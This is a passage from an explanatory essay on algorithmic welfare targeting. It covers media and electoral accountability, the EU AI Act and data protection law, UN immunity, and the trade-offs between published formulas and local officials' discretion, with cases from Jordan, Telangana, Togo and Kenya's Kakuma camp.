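Sen expected journalists and voters to expose such failures on a larger scale. In later work he argued that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. Rulers do not starve in a famine, but the risk of losing an election gives them a reason to prevent one, and journalists inform both voters and the government about conditions in distant districts. He contrasted India, which had no major famine after independence, with China, where officials hid the famine of 1959–61 from their superiors.

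Besley and Burgess (2002) tested part of this argument by comparing Indian states over time. In their model, voters cannot directly see how hard a politician works to protect people from a disaster. The more voters know and the more of them vote, the more a politician gains by responding. Consistent with this, when food production fell or floods damaged crops, state governments distributed more food and spent more on disaster relief where newspaper circulation was higher and elections held governments more to account.

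This evidence concerns disasters that hit many people at once and are visible to reporters. A mistaken database match affects one family at a time, and that family may not know that its neighbours have had the same trouble. Besley, Burgess and Prat stress that the media's effect depends on their incentives to produce information, and investigating welfare software is slow and expensive. The Telangana investigation took a year and depended on a charity's funding. Sen also recognised that Indian democracy had done much less about chronic hunger than about famine. Wrong exclusions are more like chronic hunger, because they are spread out and rarely make news.

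Elections offer little protection to refugees in Kakuma, who cannot vote out the Kenyan officials who helped to assign their categories. The donors who pay for their rations answer to voters in other countries. Journalists can reach those voters, and did when they linked child malnutrition in Kakuma to the American aid cuts. But it is harder to tell a story about a family in the wrong category than one about children dying after a funding cut.

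### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. Authorities that use such a system must tell people that it helps make decisions about them, assign trained staff to oversee it, and assess in advance how it could affect fundamental rights.

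These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A European benefits office could therefore keep using an old system that does not comply for two years and eight months after the rules begin.

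The Act's *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The amendments do not postpone this article, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules for classifying those start in December 2027, so the article may have little effect before then. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out further limits, including exceptions that take some systems out of the high-risk class. Bee would have learned about the car from an explanation, but the article does not specify who must reverse a wrong decision or how quickly.

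None of this helps a family in Jordan, Telangana or Togo. The Act applies to AI systems that companies sell or put into service in the European Union, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. It also covers organisations based in the Union that use AI. But the clause on benefits concerns systems used by or for public authorities, so it may not cover a European charity that ranks households in Kenya for its own aid.

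European data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, and it usually lets that person ask for human review. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 contains a similar right. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because an official who approves whatever the software recommends might count as a human decision maker. The European Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Courts elsewhere could apply the same reasoning to a welfare official who relies on a matching score.

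A refugee with a complaint against WFP faces a different obstacle, which is legal immunity. Under a 1946 convention that Kenya has joined, the United Nations, including WFP, is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity. The convention also requires the UN to provide other ways to settle private disputes, but people have struggled to enforce this requirement. When Haitians sought compensation for the cholera that peacekeepers had brought to their country in 2010, the UN rejected their claims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. A refugee could try suing Kenya's government, since officials took part in the ranking and the constitution gives every person a right to be free from hunger, but this would not hold WFP responsible for its share.

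Immunity is justified because it stops a hostile government from using its courts to seize food or dictate who receives it, but it makes an agency's own rules more important. Under principles that the United Nations system adopted in 2022, people should know when an algorithm informs a decision affecting their rights and should have access to the reasons. WFP also has an AI strategy for 2025 to 2027. Such policies can change what staff do, but the agency interprets them itself, and a refugee cannot take it to court for ignoring them.

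Rules about AI may also fail to cover the systems that matter most to the people being ranked. The categories in Kenya's camps apparently did not come from machine learning, and researchers who read the Jordanian government's technical account of Takaful could not tell what kind of algorithm the programme used. A family that loses its food needs a reason and a way to appeal, whether a neural network, a points table or a clerk made the decision. The Indian Supreme Court's order handled this better than a law about AI would, because it dealt with how the state had cancelled the cards.

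### A formula or a local official

Governments defend scoring by comparing it with what came before. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for information technology in Telangana, told the journalists that in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was transparent. This defence has some merit. A researcher can run a formula on thousands of invented households, change one trait at a time and measure how the result changes. An official who favours relatives is much harder to test and will not necessarily make the same choice twice. An agency that finds a fault in a formula can also correct it for everyone at once.

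The argument works only if the formula is public, and neither Jordan nor Telangana published theirs. Secrecy did not stop applicants in Jordan from gaming the formula, which is what agencies often worry would happen if they published it. People in the village of Burbaita had worked out that owning a car counted against them, and one local activist had six or seven neighbours' cars registered in his name. Secrecy mostly harmed applicants who had not guessed the rules or had nobody to help them.

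Publication helps families only if they can follow the calculation. A family could check a short list of points for its roof, rooms and livestock. It could do little with a model like Togo's, which combines hundreds of statistics about phone calls, even if the government published all the code. Expert auditors could still test such a model if they had the data and a survey of living standards. For a matching system like Samagra Vedika, they would also need the matching threshold and samples of the underlying records, because the state's eligibility rules were already public and Bee's exclusion came from a bad match.

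Local officials have some advantages too. Masood says people used to be able to go to them for answers, but now the officials do not know the answers themselves. An official who visits can see that a family has no car. In the Ethiopian experiment, leaders with more discretion reached more households affected by conflict. A bad threshold also harms people across a whole state on the same day, which a corrupt official in one area cannot do. A reasonable arrangement would let officials add families the formula missed, with written reasons, but require a visit before anyone removes a family. Telangana did nearly the reverse by requiring evidence from officials who wanted to keep a family the software had rejected.

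Even a complete audit might miss a mistake about causes. Mariam, who also lives in Burbaita, received Takaful payments in 2021 and lost them in 2022. She blames the family's old car, which they use to fetch water and sometimes cannot afford to fill with diesel. The record of the car is correct, and an auditor might well confirm that Jordanians with cars are richer on average. To see the problem, the auditor would have to ask what happens to a family like hers if it sells the car to qualify for aid and then has no way to fetch water.
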